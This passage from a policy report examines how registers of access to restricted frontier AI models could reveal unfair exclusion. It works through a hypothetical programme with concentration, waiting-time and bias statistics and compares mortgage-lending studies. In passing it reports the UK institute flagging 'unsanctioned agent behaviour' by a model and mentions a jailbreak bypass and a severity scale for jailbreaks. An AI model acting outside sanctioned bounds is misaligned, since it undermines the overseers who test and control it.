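Neither the agency nor the developer applied, so neither is among the 240 grantees, and staff would have to add their rows by hand. Both rows are important because the developer's employees can use a model before anyone outside has heard of it, and an agency that advises on who gets access has a stake in the decision if it also uses the model. American agencies are already customers as well as gatekeepers. FedScoop reported that Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 through its own government product, a week after Amazon put the model in its US government cloud.

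### The number and mix of holders

The simplest measure is the number of holders at each tier, with the share that falls in each category:

share of a category = 100 × holders in that category ÷ all holders at the tier.

Anthropic has published enough to calculate the shares of US-based organisations and investors among Glasswing's eleven launch partners, but very few others. All eleven are headquartered in the United States, and four (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, or 36%) have announced investments in Anthropic. A full register would show whether investors are equally common among the roughly 190 other organisations or whether Anthropic named its closest partners first.

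Anthropic described the 150 organisations it added in June more loosely. It said they were based in more than 15 countries and included companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which were under-represented in the first group. The 150 could include 135 American organisations and one from each of 15 other countries, or only one-tenth of them could be American. A one-line count by country would remove the ambiguity.

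### How concentrated the use is

Holders at the same tier may use it very unequally. Economists measure this kind of inequality with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

One user with everything gives 100² = 10,000, the maximum. Ten equal users give 10 × 10² = 1,000.

At Lantern, one of the ten Tier 2 holders accounts for 40% of use, two account for 15% each, and the other seven split the remaining 30%, about 4.3% each. The index is

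40² + 15² + 15² + 7 × (30/7)² = 1,600 + 225 + 225 + 129 ≈ 2,180.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives 4.6, which means use of the tier is about as concentrated as if between four and five organisations shared it equally.

Suppose that over the next six months Lantern admits ten more organisations to Tier 2.

| | End of June | End of December |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 2 holders | 10 | 20 |
| Largest holder | 40% | 50% |
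| Next two holders | 15% each | 12% each |
| Other seven original holders | 4.3% each | 2.3% each |
| Ten new holders | None | 1% each |
| Index | 2,180 | 2,830 |
| Equivalent number of equal users | 4.6 | 3.5 |

The ten newcomers to Lantern's strongest tier together account for only 10% of its use, while the largest holder's share has risen from 40% to 50%. Lantern could still truthfully announce that it had doubled access to the tier. The newcomers barely affect the index, since a 1% share adds one point, while the largest holder's rise adds 900.

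The index can rise for innocent reasons. The largest holder may maintain the most software, and newcomers often need months to get started. The index also depends on the unit used, since counting the text processed gives more weight to a company that automatically scans its code every night than to a small team that asks a few difficult questions. Lantern should choose one unit and keep it, because changing the unit could move the index even if behaviour stayed the same.

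Ownership and internal use can change the index substantially. If the two holders with 15% belonged to the same parent company, their combined 30% would raise the June index from about 2,180 to 2,630. If Lantern's own staff used Tier 2 as much as all ten grantees together, Lantern would account for half of all use and the index would be about 3,040. Lantern should publish the index both with and without its own use.

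When American competition regulators review mergers, they treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. They chose that threshold with sellers and prices in mind, so it is a poor guide to a tier with ten vetted users, where the direction of change is more informative than the level. Lantern can publish the index without disclosing any holder's share. From an index of 2,180, a reader can work out only that the largest share is between about 22% (the index divided by 100) and 47% (its square root). Anthropic's Glasswing announcements contain no usage shares, so outsiders can't calculate the index for the real programme.

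### Time from first holder to general availability

The third measure is a waiting time for the public:

time to general availability = date anyone can use it − date the first outside holder could.

The model version needs to be specified because the public version of Anthropic's Mythos models has some functions blocked. The table counts from early April, when Glasswing's first partners received Mythos Preview.

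| What the public can use | Generally available from | Time since early April |
|---|---|---|
| A model of this class, behind safeguards (Fable 5) | 9 June, with an interruption from 12 June to 1 July | About two months |
| Such a model for finding software vulnerabilities (Fable 5.1) | 1 September | Almost five months |
| The version with fewer safeguards (Mythos) | Not by mid-November | More than seven months so far |

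At the June launch, Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most customers had general access from that month. Testers who write exploits for authorised attacks still could not use the model for that work in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the public model could now find vulnerabilities, but the safeguards still sent exploit writing, penetration testing and scans of compiled programs to older models. Lantern should therefore measure the time to general availability separately for each function, since a single date for the model would hide the functions that remain restricted.

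Anthropic also keeps replacing its restricted models. Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview in June, Mythos 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes another successor that only vetted organisations could use in mid-November. Fable 5.1, the safeguarded version, became generally available on the same day Mythos 5.1 was released, but organisations with access to Mythos kept their advantage in restricted functions.

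A developer can make the measure more useful by stating in advance how long it expects a restriction to last. Anthropic came close in June, when it predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and that some might release them without safeguards. By that forecast, the case for restricting the original Mythos Preview should weaken between December 2026 and June 2027. If the functions were still closed after that, outsiders could ask what the restriction was protecting.

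### From more than fifteen countries to one

The country column would have changed abruptly during 2026. After the June export control directive, the first holders to regain Mythos 5 were "a set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure", according to Anthropic, quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers*. When the controls ended, access to Mythos 5 stayed with US organisations while Anthropic coordinated with the government over Glasswing's other domestic and foreign partners.

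Mythos 5.1 began in the same way on 1 September. Anthropic wrote that only a set of US organisations had it, and that the company was working with the government to reach more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". Foreign partners may have kept the older Mythos Preview throughout, since the directive didn't name it, but access to the newest Mythos model had narrowed from partners in many countries to American ones alone. Anthropic's November page for Mythos 5.2 mentions vetted organisations without naming their countries, so outsiders couldn't tell whether access had widened again.

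### The UK institute's exclusion

The narrowing affected one of the main outside testers, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release. A minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Hansard, Parliament's official record.

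AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relayed a Financial Times report, described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Comparable American organisations had received the model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". ITPro quoted the letter in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The letter supports Anthropic's own statement but isn't independent evidence, since de Zoete was repeating what the company had said.

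On 24 September, two days after Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

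A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to review the models and secure US systems before the companies shared them with partners. This is understandable, because a model that finds flaws in software will find them in American software, and each additional organisation with early access could leak the model or its findings. The official added that the companies were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI had nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September. Either the policy allowed foreign testing after the American review, or it was newer than the official suggested.

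The companies said less. Anthropic's release post reported the US-only limit without giving a reason, and the company didn't reply to ITPro's questions. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Accounts also differ on who decided. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1, while Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that a White House order had prompted Anthropic to restrict it. The decision record has a field for government requests to settle such disagreements.

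UK officials told the Financial Times they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. In public, the British government played down the effect and said that AI risks don't stop at national borders. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release testing, so its exclusion also removes a safety check on the models. They note that AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model and depends on the companies' goodwill.

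Anthropic excluded every organisation outside the United States, so nationality explains AISI's exclusion better than a wish to punish it for recently reporting what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. But a nationality rule doesn't fit the definition of a safety restriction well either, unless it ends when the American review does.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reinstated AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Butcher's summary, the newspaper credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. If lobbying was decisive, political ties helped to reopen access that officials had closed on security grounds. A finished review could also explain the reinstatement, but nobody has published the date of one.

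Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the exclusion lasted 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. Counted from the release of Mythos 5.1, it lasted 40 days. AISI also lost its chance to test that model before release. A register with start and end dates for each model would have let outsiders determine the exact length of the exclusion without relying on newspaper dates.

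### Insiders and outsiders

A register would also show how far outside testers and researchers lag behind the developer's own staff in model access. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay written around the end of June 2026, calls this the "model access gap". It defines insiders as a frontier laboratory's employees and outsiders as external safety researchers, auditors and others working to make AI turn out well. The essay leaves out the general public, rival laboratories and, for the most part, governments. The author expects public models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones and wants the safety community to make closing the gap a top priority.

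The argument depends on how the value of a lag changes over time. Let U(T) be the uplift from the best model at date T, meaning how many times faster people work with its help. For outsiders who are δ months behind, the gap is

U(T) ÷ U(T − δ).

If uplift doubles every three months, outsiders who are three months behind always have half the uplift that insiders have. If growth speeds up, the same lag leaves them with a smaller fraction each year. The essay takes the following forecasts for software research from the AI Futures model, which projects the pace of AI progress. The last column is calculated by division.

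| Date | Uplift from the best model | From a model three months older | From a model six months older | Gap at a three-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | About 2 | About 1.5 | 1.4 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 | 9 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 | 20 |

These numbers are speculative, and the author expects them to overstate the gap because AI speeds up most of outsiders' work less than it speeds up software work. Even if the forecast is badly wrong, the main point could still hold that an unchanged delay becomes a larger disadvantage if progress accelerates.

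The essay lists five causes of a gap, with the most serious first, and a register could help to track each one:

- a developer never releases its best model, so only its own row has a start date;
- it releases the model late, which shows in the difference between start dates;
- it adds safeguards that don't bind its staff, so outsiders have a lower tier;
- it charges prices or sets limits that outsiders can't manage, which holds down their share of use;
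- it lets only staff train the model further on their own tasks, which a description of each tier's permitted functions would reveal.

The author ranked safeguards third and doubted that they were a problem yet. Several people who replied disagreed. One said that cyber safeguards had been a huge problem for their group's research on controlling AI systems. Another, who develops evaluation methods at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI can do, thought that always working behind Fable's safeguards would seriously damage METR's ability to measure AI's contribution to AI research. METR had publicly reported receiving GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for pre-release testing, whereas Apollo Research, another evaluator, did not have Fable without its strict safeguards.

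The author saw about a 10% chance that public releases would end completely, and one person replied by asking how companies would keep their revenue growing without selling better models. So far developers have kept selling better models, and the gap remains mainly in the functions that safeguards block.

The replies also showed that some testers were reluctant to discuss their own access, which is an obstacle to any register. A tester known to have an unrestricted model might attract thieves, and other groups might press the developer for the same access. A critic answered that a company can easily turn down such requests, and that evaluators do harm by keeping quiet when they lack access. Another commenter expected developers to restrict their best models to fewer and fewer employees, so the developer's row should give the number of staff with access.

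### The Federal Reserve's list of applicants

The closest precedent for naming both applicants and outcomes comes from banking. A master account at one of the twelve regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lets a financial institution hold deposits and settle payments there directly. Institutions without one must settle through an institution that has one. Like a place in a trusted-access programme, a master account is valuable, and the organisation that grants it can cite the safety of the wider system when it refuses.

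Senator Pat Toomey, the senior Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, spent much of 2022 asking how the Fed made these decisions. In one case, Reserve Trust, a small Colorado company with a former Fed governor on its board, obtained an account after an initial refusal. The regional bank responsible said it had followed its normal process. In a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee (2022), Toomey called access to the payment system "a highly valuable public good" and complained that the Fed had refused to provide information about applications.

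The Fed had started to respond by then. The Congressional Research Service's *Banking Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* records that the Fed issued guidance in August 2022 on how it would evaluate applications, and in November proposed a quarterly list of institutions with accounts. In December, Congress passed Toomey's provision, which required a public database of those institutions and of everyone that had requested access, with the status of each request. Including the applicants let outsiders compare approvals with total requests. The Federal Reserve's *Guidelines for Evaluating Account and Services Requests* (2023) explains that the Fed dropped its own plan because the new law required substantially similar disclosures.

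The Federal Reserve (2023) published the database on 16 June 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Master Account and Services Database* page describes two parts. The first lists institutions with access, including those that settle through another institution's account, and an AI register could similarly show organisations that reach a tier through a contractor or parent company. The second lists institutions that requested access after 23 December 2022, or had a request pending on that date, with the status of each request. By law, a request includes any "formal indication" that an organisation intends to seek access (Federal Reserve, *Section 11C. Master Account and Services Database*), so a programme with a similar rule would have to list some enquiries as well as completed forms.

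The database leaves out several things that matter for AI. It omits requests that the Fed settled before late December 2022. The Fed's description of its contents includes neither reasons for refusals nor how much each institution uses its access, and nobody could calculate a concentration index without usage figures. The U.S. Code also excludes accounts that Reserve Banks run for "official accountholders", which include foreign states, central banks, international organisations and some government entities. A register of AI holders that copied this exclusion would omit the agencies that influence who else gets access.

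Quarterly updates would also be too slow. The database's 27 March 2026 update had data from the end of February. An exclusion as short as AISI's, which lasted 17 days, could begin and end between two quarterly updates and go unrecorded unless the register kept dated entries for access that had ended.

With the database, anyone can now look up an applicant's name and see whether its request is still open. The effect on the Fed's decisions is much harder to establish, because the database has no earlier refusals to compare with later ones. The Fed had also adopted new criteria only four months before the law passed, so those criteria could explain any change in approvals after 2022 as easily as the publicity could.

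## Testing the data for drift

A long wait, a high approval rate or a closed list of access holders can be consistent with either a safety restriction or exclusive control. Outsiders learn more if they decide in advance what each explanation predicts, then check the figures where the predictions differ. The last column of the table gives an innocent cause for each pattern that would suggest exclusive control.

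| Figure | Safety restriction predicts | Exclusive control predicts | Innocent cause of the same pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial rates by type of applicant | Similar rates for firms with similar security and purposes | Higher rates for rivals of the developer and its partners | Rivals may want to do riskier work |
| Waiting times | Longer waits for complex cases, whoever applies | Longer waits for unconnected firms in the same risk class | Reviewers already hold checks on existing customers |
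| Reversals on appeal | Similar rates for all types of applicant | An independent panel reverses more denials of unconnected firms | Unconnected firms may appeal only when their case is strong |
| Tier mix | Tiers follow the work that holders do | Connected firms fill the strongest tier | Firms that maintain critical software are often big customers |
| Limits after safeguards improve | Limits loosen within a stated time | Limits stay, or a new reason replaces the old one | A new version of the model may be more dangerous |
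| Limits after a rival releases similar capability | Limits loosen | Limits stay | The rival's model may be weaker at the restricted function |

The last two rows offer some of the best evidence because they depend little on a reviewer's opinion of any one firm. For example, some of Lantern's refusals depend on the lack of an open model that matches Tier 2. If one appears, outsiders can check how many of those refusals staff reopen, and how soon.

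People will still disagree about whether a rival's model is "similar". *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute over the June export controls to this problem, since there was no shared way to measure how much the reported bypass added to what other public models could do. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic proposed a draft scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores 0 if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with equivalent surrounding software and no extra expert help.

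Outsiders could apply the same rule to a restricted function. But Anthropic is developing the scale with its Glasswing partners, who would lose an advantage if the function became public, so somebody without access should run the comparison. Riegler and colleagues also stress that hacking ability depends on both the model and the software around it, so two models could match in one setting and differ in another.

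### Comparing competitors with other applicants

Lantern decided 300 applications, 30 of them from competitors, meaning firms that compete with the developer or with one of its customers or investors. The commercial-ties field in the decision record identifies these firms. Lantern granted 15 of the 30 applications from competitors (50%) and 225 of the other 270 (83%).

At Lantern's overall rate of 80%, competitors would have received 24 grants, nine more than they got. Chance alone would produce a shortfall this large less than once in a thousand half-years, so the two groups differ in something that affects the outcome. They might differ in risk, and the record gives a risk class for each applicant.

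| Risk class | Competitors granted | Others granted |
|---|---|---|
| High | 9 of 24 (38%) | 25 of 66 (38%) |
| Low | 6 of 6 (100%) | 200 of 204 (98%) |
| Both | 15 of 30 (50%) | 225 of 270 (83%) |

Within each class the gap vanishes. Competitors did worse overall because 80% of them were in the high-risk class, compared with 24% of the others. To put this in one number, apply each class's overall approval rate to the competitors in it:

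24 × 34/90 + 6 × 206/210 = 9.07 + 5.89 ≈ 14.96.

Lantern gave competitors 15 grants, almost exactly the number this calculation predicts. The method, called the Mantel–Haenszel comparison, extends to as many classes as the data can support.

But the result depends on the risk class, which Lantern's own reviewers assign. Suppose competitors were no riskier than other firms, so that only about seven of the 30 belonged in the high-risk class. At the approval rates for other firms, they would have received about 25 grants. A reviewer who wanted to keep competitors out could have wrongly put 17 more of them in the high-risk class and treated every firm in that class alike, and the table would look the same.

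Lantern could avoid this problem by using facts that the reviewer doesn't control and others can check, such as whether a firm uses phishing-resistant logins, how many staff it has and which function it asked for. It could also remove the names and commercial ties from a sample of files and ask outside specialists to assign the risk class again. If they agreed with the reviewers on most competitors, the risk class would be a much better explanation of the gap.

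### What outsiders found in mortgage data

American mortgage lending is the longest test of whether outsiders can find unfair treatment in published decisions. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 made lenders report how many loans they made and where. According to *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992), those data were never much use for judging a bank because they left out rejected applicants. Few loans in a black neighbourhood could reflect lenders' decisions or a lack of applications. A list of organisations with access to an AI model has the same weakness, because it leaves out those that were refused.

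Amendments in 1989 required lenders to report each applicant's race, sex and income, and whether they approved the application. The first figures, for 1990, showed that lenders turned down black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white ones. In Boston, they turned down high-income minority applicants more often than low-income white ones. Lenders replied that the figures left out credit histories, debts and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home.

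The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston tested that reply. With the support of the other bank regulators, it asked 131 lenders for 38 more facts about every black and Hispanic applicant and about a random sample of 3,300 white applicants. The researchers dropped applications that were incomplete, withdrawn or not for buying a home, which left 3,062. Lenders had denied 10.3% of the 2,340 white applicants and 28.1% of the 722 minority applicants.

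Munnell and colleagues then used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the chance of denial while holding the others constant:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + r × minority.

Here p is the probability of denial, and each x is a characteristic such as the applicant's debt payments as a share of income. "Minority" is 1 for black and Hispanic applicants and 0 for white ones. If race made no difference, r would be close to zero. The estimate was 0.68, which roughly doubles the odds of denial, raising a 10% chance of denial to about 18%.

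The study confirmed this with a simpler calculation, which estimated how often lenders would have denied minority applicants if they had treated them like white applicants with the same characteristics. The predicted denial rate was 20.2%, but the actual rate was 28.1%. Differences in finances, property and neighbourhood therefore explained 9.9 points of the 17.8-point gap between minority and white applicants, leaving 7.9 points unexplained. The remaining gap is easy to misquote because its size as a percentage depends on the baseline. The study described minority applicants as roughly 60% more likely to be refused, measuring from the lower white denial rate. The Cleveland Fed's *Measuring Pricing Bias in Mortgages* (1998) put the figure at roughly 40%, which matches 28.1 ÷ 20.2.

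The study also suggested how the gap arose. Lenders approved 97% of minority applicants with clean records. But fewer than one borrower in five had such a record, and lenders seemed more willing to overlook the flaws of white applicants. Almost every refusal could be defended, so the researchers expected an examiner reading one bank's files to find only the most flagrant abuses. Reviewers at Lantern have similar room for discretion, since an expert can find some weakness in almost any company's security.

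### The dispute over missing facts

Critics soon argued that the researchers had still left out relevant facts. In American Banker's *Boston Fed's Bias Study Was Deeply Flawed*, the economist Mark Zandi added several, including whether the applicant's credit history met the lender's guidelines and whether the lender had been unable to verify some information. With these included, the excess denial rate for minority applicants fell from 60% to 23%.

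Browne and Tootell, two of the study's economists, replied in 1995 that lenders had answered the guidelines question after deciding the case. Some had marked refused applicants with almost no credit problems as failing the guidelines, apparently because they took the question to cover the whole application. Adding this answer therefore came close to using the decision to explain itself. Doing so reduced the race coefficient from 0.62 to 0.47 in their version of the model, and the effect remained statistically significant. Lantern's risk class has the same fault as the guidelines answer, because a reviewer may fill it in with the outcome already in mind.

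On the separate question of errors, Reason's *Regulation* (1994) cited David Horne, who reported errors of varying size in 58% of the applications that lenders had denied but the Boston model predicted they would approve. Day and Liebowitz (1998), in *Mortgage Lending to Minorities*, found that the evidence of discrimination disappeared once they removed the most severe irregularities. Browne and Tootell had already rerun the model with Horne's corrections, and the race coefficient fell only from 0.62 to 0.55.

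Some of the supposed errors were disagreements about what counts as a denial. When an applicant declines a lender's offer of a different loan, the reporting rules require the lender to record a denial, but Horne wanted to count an approval. Lantern would face the same question whenever a firm asked for Tier 2, was offered Tier 1 and declined it. Its staff need a written rule before the first such case, since the choice will affect the denial rate.

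Glennon and Stengel (1994), economists at another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also re-examined the data in *An Evaluation of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's Study*. They accepted many of the criticisms and found numerous mistakes in the information that lenders had supplied. The race effect still appeared in several alternative models and after they corrected the more obvious mistakes. They attributed about half of the gap in denial rates to differences between applicants and half to differences in treatment, and called their result a "qualified confirmation". On balance, lenders in Boston probably did treat similar applicants differently in 1990, though the size of the effect is less certain.

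More recent work finds a much smaller effect. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential data and found that observable risk explained most of the gap in denials. Between one and two percentage points remained, at least partly because of unobserved risk factors. By contrast, NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* summarised research on lending from 2009 to 2015, which found that face-to-face lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable non-minority applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no such difference.

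Gaps in mortgage denial rates between black and white applicants are still large in the raw public data. The MortgagePoint's *Mortgage Denial Gaps Widened in Affordability-Strapped Areas* (2026) describes an analysis by the property company Zillow that found higher denial rates for black applicants in all 50 of the largest metropolitan areas. In New Orleans, the rates were 40.2% for black applicants and 8.7% for white applicants. Black applicants there had a median income of $70,000, compared with $126,000 for white applicants, and the gap was generally wider in areas where incomes and debts differed more. Anyone who read only the denial rates would greatly overestimate how much of the gap comes from lenders treating similar applicants differently.

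The public HMDA figures revealed a pattern that lenders had to explain. To test their explanation, the Boston Fed, backed by the lenders' regulators, had to ask the lenders for more facts from their loan files. It then released most of its data to researchers, so critics could rerun the analysis and dispute particular variables. Published denial rates could likewise prompt an investigation of Lantern's decisions, but they wouldn't be enough to complete it.

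### Later misuse among admitted firms

An *outcome test* compares what happened after approval, which avoids arguments over what reviewers knew when they decided. If reviewers demand more of competitors, the competitors they admit should misuse the model less often than others with access. Similar rates of misuse would suggest that reviewers held everybody to the same standard. Critics of the Boston study, including the economist Gary Becker, made this argument about mortgages. They expected that if lenders discriminated, minority borrowers would default less often than white borrowers, and they saw no sign of this.

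The *inframarginality* objection is that an average covers everyone reviewers admitted, including applicants so safe that any standard would have admitted them, while the choice of standard affects only applicants near the margin. Browne and Tootell illustrated the problem with invented figures for a lender that accepts white applicants with up to a 5% chance of default but minority applicants only up to 4%. The columns show the percentage of each group in each risk band.

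| Chance of default | White applicants | Minority applicants with the same risks | Minority applicants with higher risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 1–2% | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| 2–3% | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 3–4% | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| 4–5% | 15 | 15, all denied | 15, all denied |
| Over 5% | 10, all denied | 10, all denied | 15, all denied |
| Share denied | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Average default rate of those approved | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.4% |

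When both groups have the same risks, the outcome test detects the discrimination, since approved minority borrowers default less often than white ones. In the last column the lender discriminates just as much, but fewer of its minority applicants are very safe. The minority borrowers it approves default slightly more often than white borrowers, so the test would wrongly suggest that the lender had favoured minority applicants.

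Tootell argued in 1993 that better data on borrowers would not fully solve this, because discrimination affects the applicants whom lenders turn away, and they never get a loan to default on. Discrimination can also leave the averages unchanged, as when a reviewer who dislikes a group refuses its members at random, whatever their risk.

The outcome test has a more basic problem at Lantern, which is that there are too few admitted competitors. If 2% of holders misuse the model in a year, there is a 74% chance that none of the 15 admitted competitors will, leaving no cases for comparing rates. The count also comes from the developer's own monitoring, which will catch more misuse among the holders it watches most closely. The test would work better in a lower tier with thousands of holders, especially if it compared firms that barely qualified.

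### How small a gap the data can detect

Lantern's approval rates for high-risk firms look like good evidence of fairness, because 9 of 24 and 25 of 66 are almost the same proportion. With so few cases, though, a large bias could easily go unnoticed. A standard approximation gives the smallest gap that a test will detect 80% of the time if it also raises a false alarm only 5% of the time:

gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

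The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. The sizes of the two groups are n₁ and n₂, and p is the approval rate for both together, here 34 of 90 or 0.378. Lantern's figures give

2.8 × √(0.378 × 0.622 × (1/24 + 1/66)) ≈ 0.32,

or 32 percentage points. If reviewers approved 38% of other high-risk firms and only 18% of competitors, the test would miss the bias nearly six times in ten.

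The same formula shows why the Boston researchers could find an effect. With 2,340 white and 722 minority applicants, a simple comparison would detect a gap of about four points, and they found a gap of nearly eight after adjustment. Mortgage data can support much finer comparisons, since lenders received 13.5 million applications in 2025 (Richardson 2026, *A Stagnant Mortgage Market*).

Dividing the data leaves fewer cases in each group. Browne and Tootell split their sample by type of property, and among the 393 applications for buildings with two to four homes, the estimated effect of race almost disappeared. They found no statistical reason to treat these buildings separately. A developer accused of bias could deliberately divide its applicants by country, size and purpose until no group was large enough to show a gap.

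### Pooling and change over time

Detecting a ten-point gap at Lantern, with the same mix of applicants, would take about 940 high-risk applications, or more than five years at 90 every half-year. If four programmes of Lantern's size pooled their records, it would take about 16 months. Munnell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about banks, most of which had too few minority applicants for anyone to document bias at a single institution.

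Pooling works only if the programmes use the same fields and definitions. Analysts also have to compare competitors with other firms inside each programme, year and risk class before adding up the differences. If most competitors applied to the strictest of the four programmes, approval rates pooled across all four would show a gap even if every reviewer had been fair.

Pooling data from several programmes can also hide bias in one of them. If one programme of four had a gap of 32 points and the other three had none, the pooled gap would be about eight points, below the 16 points that the pooled data could reliably detect. The Boston researchers checked for the opposite problem, that a single large lender might account for the whole result. They analysed large and small lenders separately and found a race effect in both groups. Programmes should publish their own figures next to the pooled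 ones so that outsiders can check for both problems.

Pooling several years assumes that reviewers behaved the same way throughout, but drift is a change in their behaviour. A cumulative-sum chart looks for such changes directly, and factories have long used the method to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment. Suppose that four high-risk competitors apply to Lantern each month. At the 62% denial rate for the whole high-risk class, reviewers would refuse two or three of them. An outsider then

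1. subtracts three from the number of refusals each month;
2. adds the result to a running total, which starts at zero and never goes below it;
3. raises an alarm when the total reaches three.

If reviewers began to refuse 90% of these firms in July, the chart might look like this.

| Month | Refusals out of four | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| August | 4 | +1 | 1 |
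| September | 4 | +1 | 2 |
| October | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| November | 4 | +1 | 3, alarm |

On average, the chart would take about five months to detect a change of this size, and it would raise a false alarm about once in twelve years if nothing had changed. A smaller increase, to a 75% denial rate, would take about 17 months to detect. The chart compares reviewers only with their own past, so it would not detect that a programme had favoured its partners since it opened.

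### Deciders who know the tests

A developer that knows which figures outsiders watch can adjust them. Under the rule above, reviewers could refuse three of every four high-risk competitors each month, and the running total would never change. They could also return competitors' applications as incomplete or leave them open, since the main comparison excludes both. Outsiders should therefore check whether competitors are more common among the 100 applications that Lantern returned or hadn't decided. Munnell and colleagues made a similar check on withdrawn mortgage applications, which some experts suspected were disguised refusals, and found that withdrawals made up about 8% of applications in both groups.

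Help during the application is harder to detect. If loan officers coached white applicants on how to present their finances, those applicants would have had stronger files, and the Boston study would have treated them as lower risks. Similarly, a reviewer at Lantern could tell a customer to fix its logins before the decision but refuse a competitor with the same fault. The audit trail records each request for information and each reply, so outsiders could compare how often reviewers gave each group a chance to correct a problem.

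Deciders can also weaken the tests by choosing which facts to collect. In 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau cut most of the optional fields from its planned data on small-business lending, including loan prices and the number of employees. In *NCRC Analysis of the CFPB's Section 1071 Rule of 2026*, Silver (2026) objected on behalf of the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, an advocacy group, that researchers would struggle to tell whether lenders treated similar businesses alike. The bureau argued that a short list of well-defined fields would produce better data and a long one might discourage lending. Lantern could use the same argument to stop collecting facts about applicants' security, which would leave outsiders with only the reviewers' risk class.

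Lantern can make gaming harder by publishing enough detail for outsiders to run tests it hasn't anticipated. A random sample of files for outside review also helps, if reviewers don't know which files it will include.

### False alarms and clearing a developer

A cautious developer can easily look biased. *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (Chernin, Oka and Oswald, 2025) gives the example of a lender that refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy. If minority applicants are more likely to have had one, the lender may deny them more often even though it applies the same rule to everyone. The article comes from Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that works on litigation, but the argument doesn't depend on its source. Similarly, if Lantern requires phishing-resistant logins and its competitors are mostly small, young firms, this sensible rule will exclude them at a higher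 rate than other applicants.

Running more tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. An outsider who runs 20 independent comparisons on a perfectly fair programme, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of finding at least one suspicious result. A developer that publishes a lot of data therefore risks more false accusations than one that publishes nothing. It might respond by admitting a competitor it had good reason to refuse, which would be bad for security. Outsiders can reduce the risk by stating their tests before they see the data and checking any surprising result against the next half-year's figures.

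A test that finds no significant difference is not enough to clear a developer. Lantern's two approval rates in the high-risk class differ by only 0.4 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 23 points against competitors to 22 points in their favour. Outsiders who considered a ten-point gap worrying would need at least 460 high-risk applications to rule it out, even if the two rates remained this close.

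Reading the files can't settle the matter alone either. An article from the Boston Fed noted that HMDA data could neither prove nor disprove bias, and that detecting it required a thorough review of each bank's policies and practices. Yet the Boston study found that a reviewer who wants a respectable reason for refusing somebody will usually find one. A better standard would combine the figures with checks that a biased developer would probably fail:

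- outside specialists who don't know the applicants' names put most of the same competitors in the high-risk class;
- existing holders, including the developer's customers, met the rules that reviewers cited against competitors on the day they gained access;
- competitors that fix the stated fault and reapply get in as often as other firms that do so;
- Lantern reopens refusals when the condition on which they depended no longer holds.

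If the specialists put 22 of the 24 high-risk competitors in the same class and the other checks came out well, Lantern's explanation for the original 33-point gap would be convincing, though the figures alone couldn't rule out a smaller bias. If they agreed on only eight, the equal approval rates within each class would no longer count in Lantern's favour.

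## The privacy and security costs of publication, and ways to reduce them

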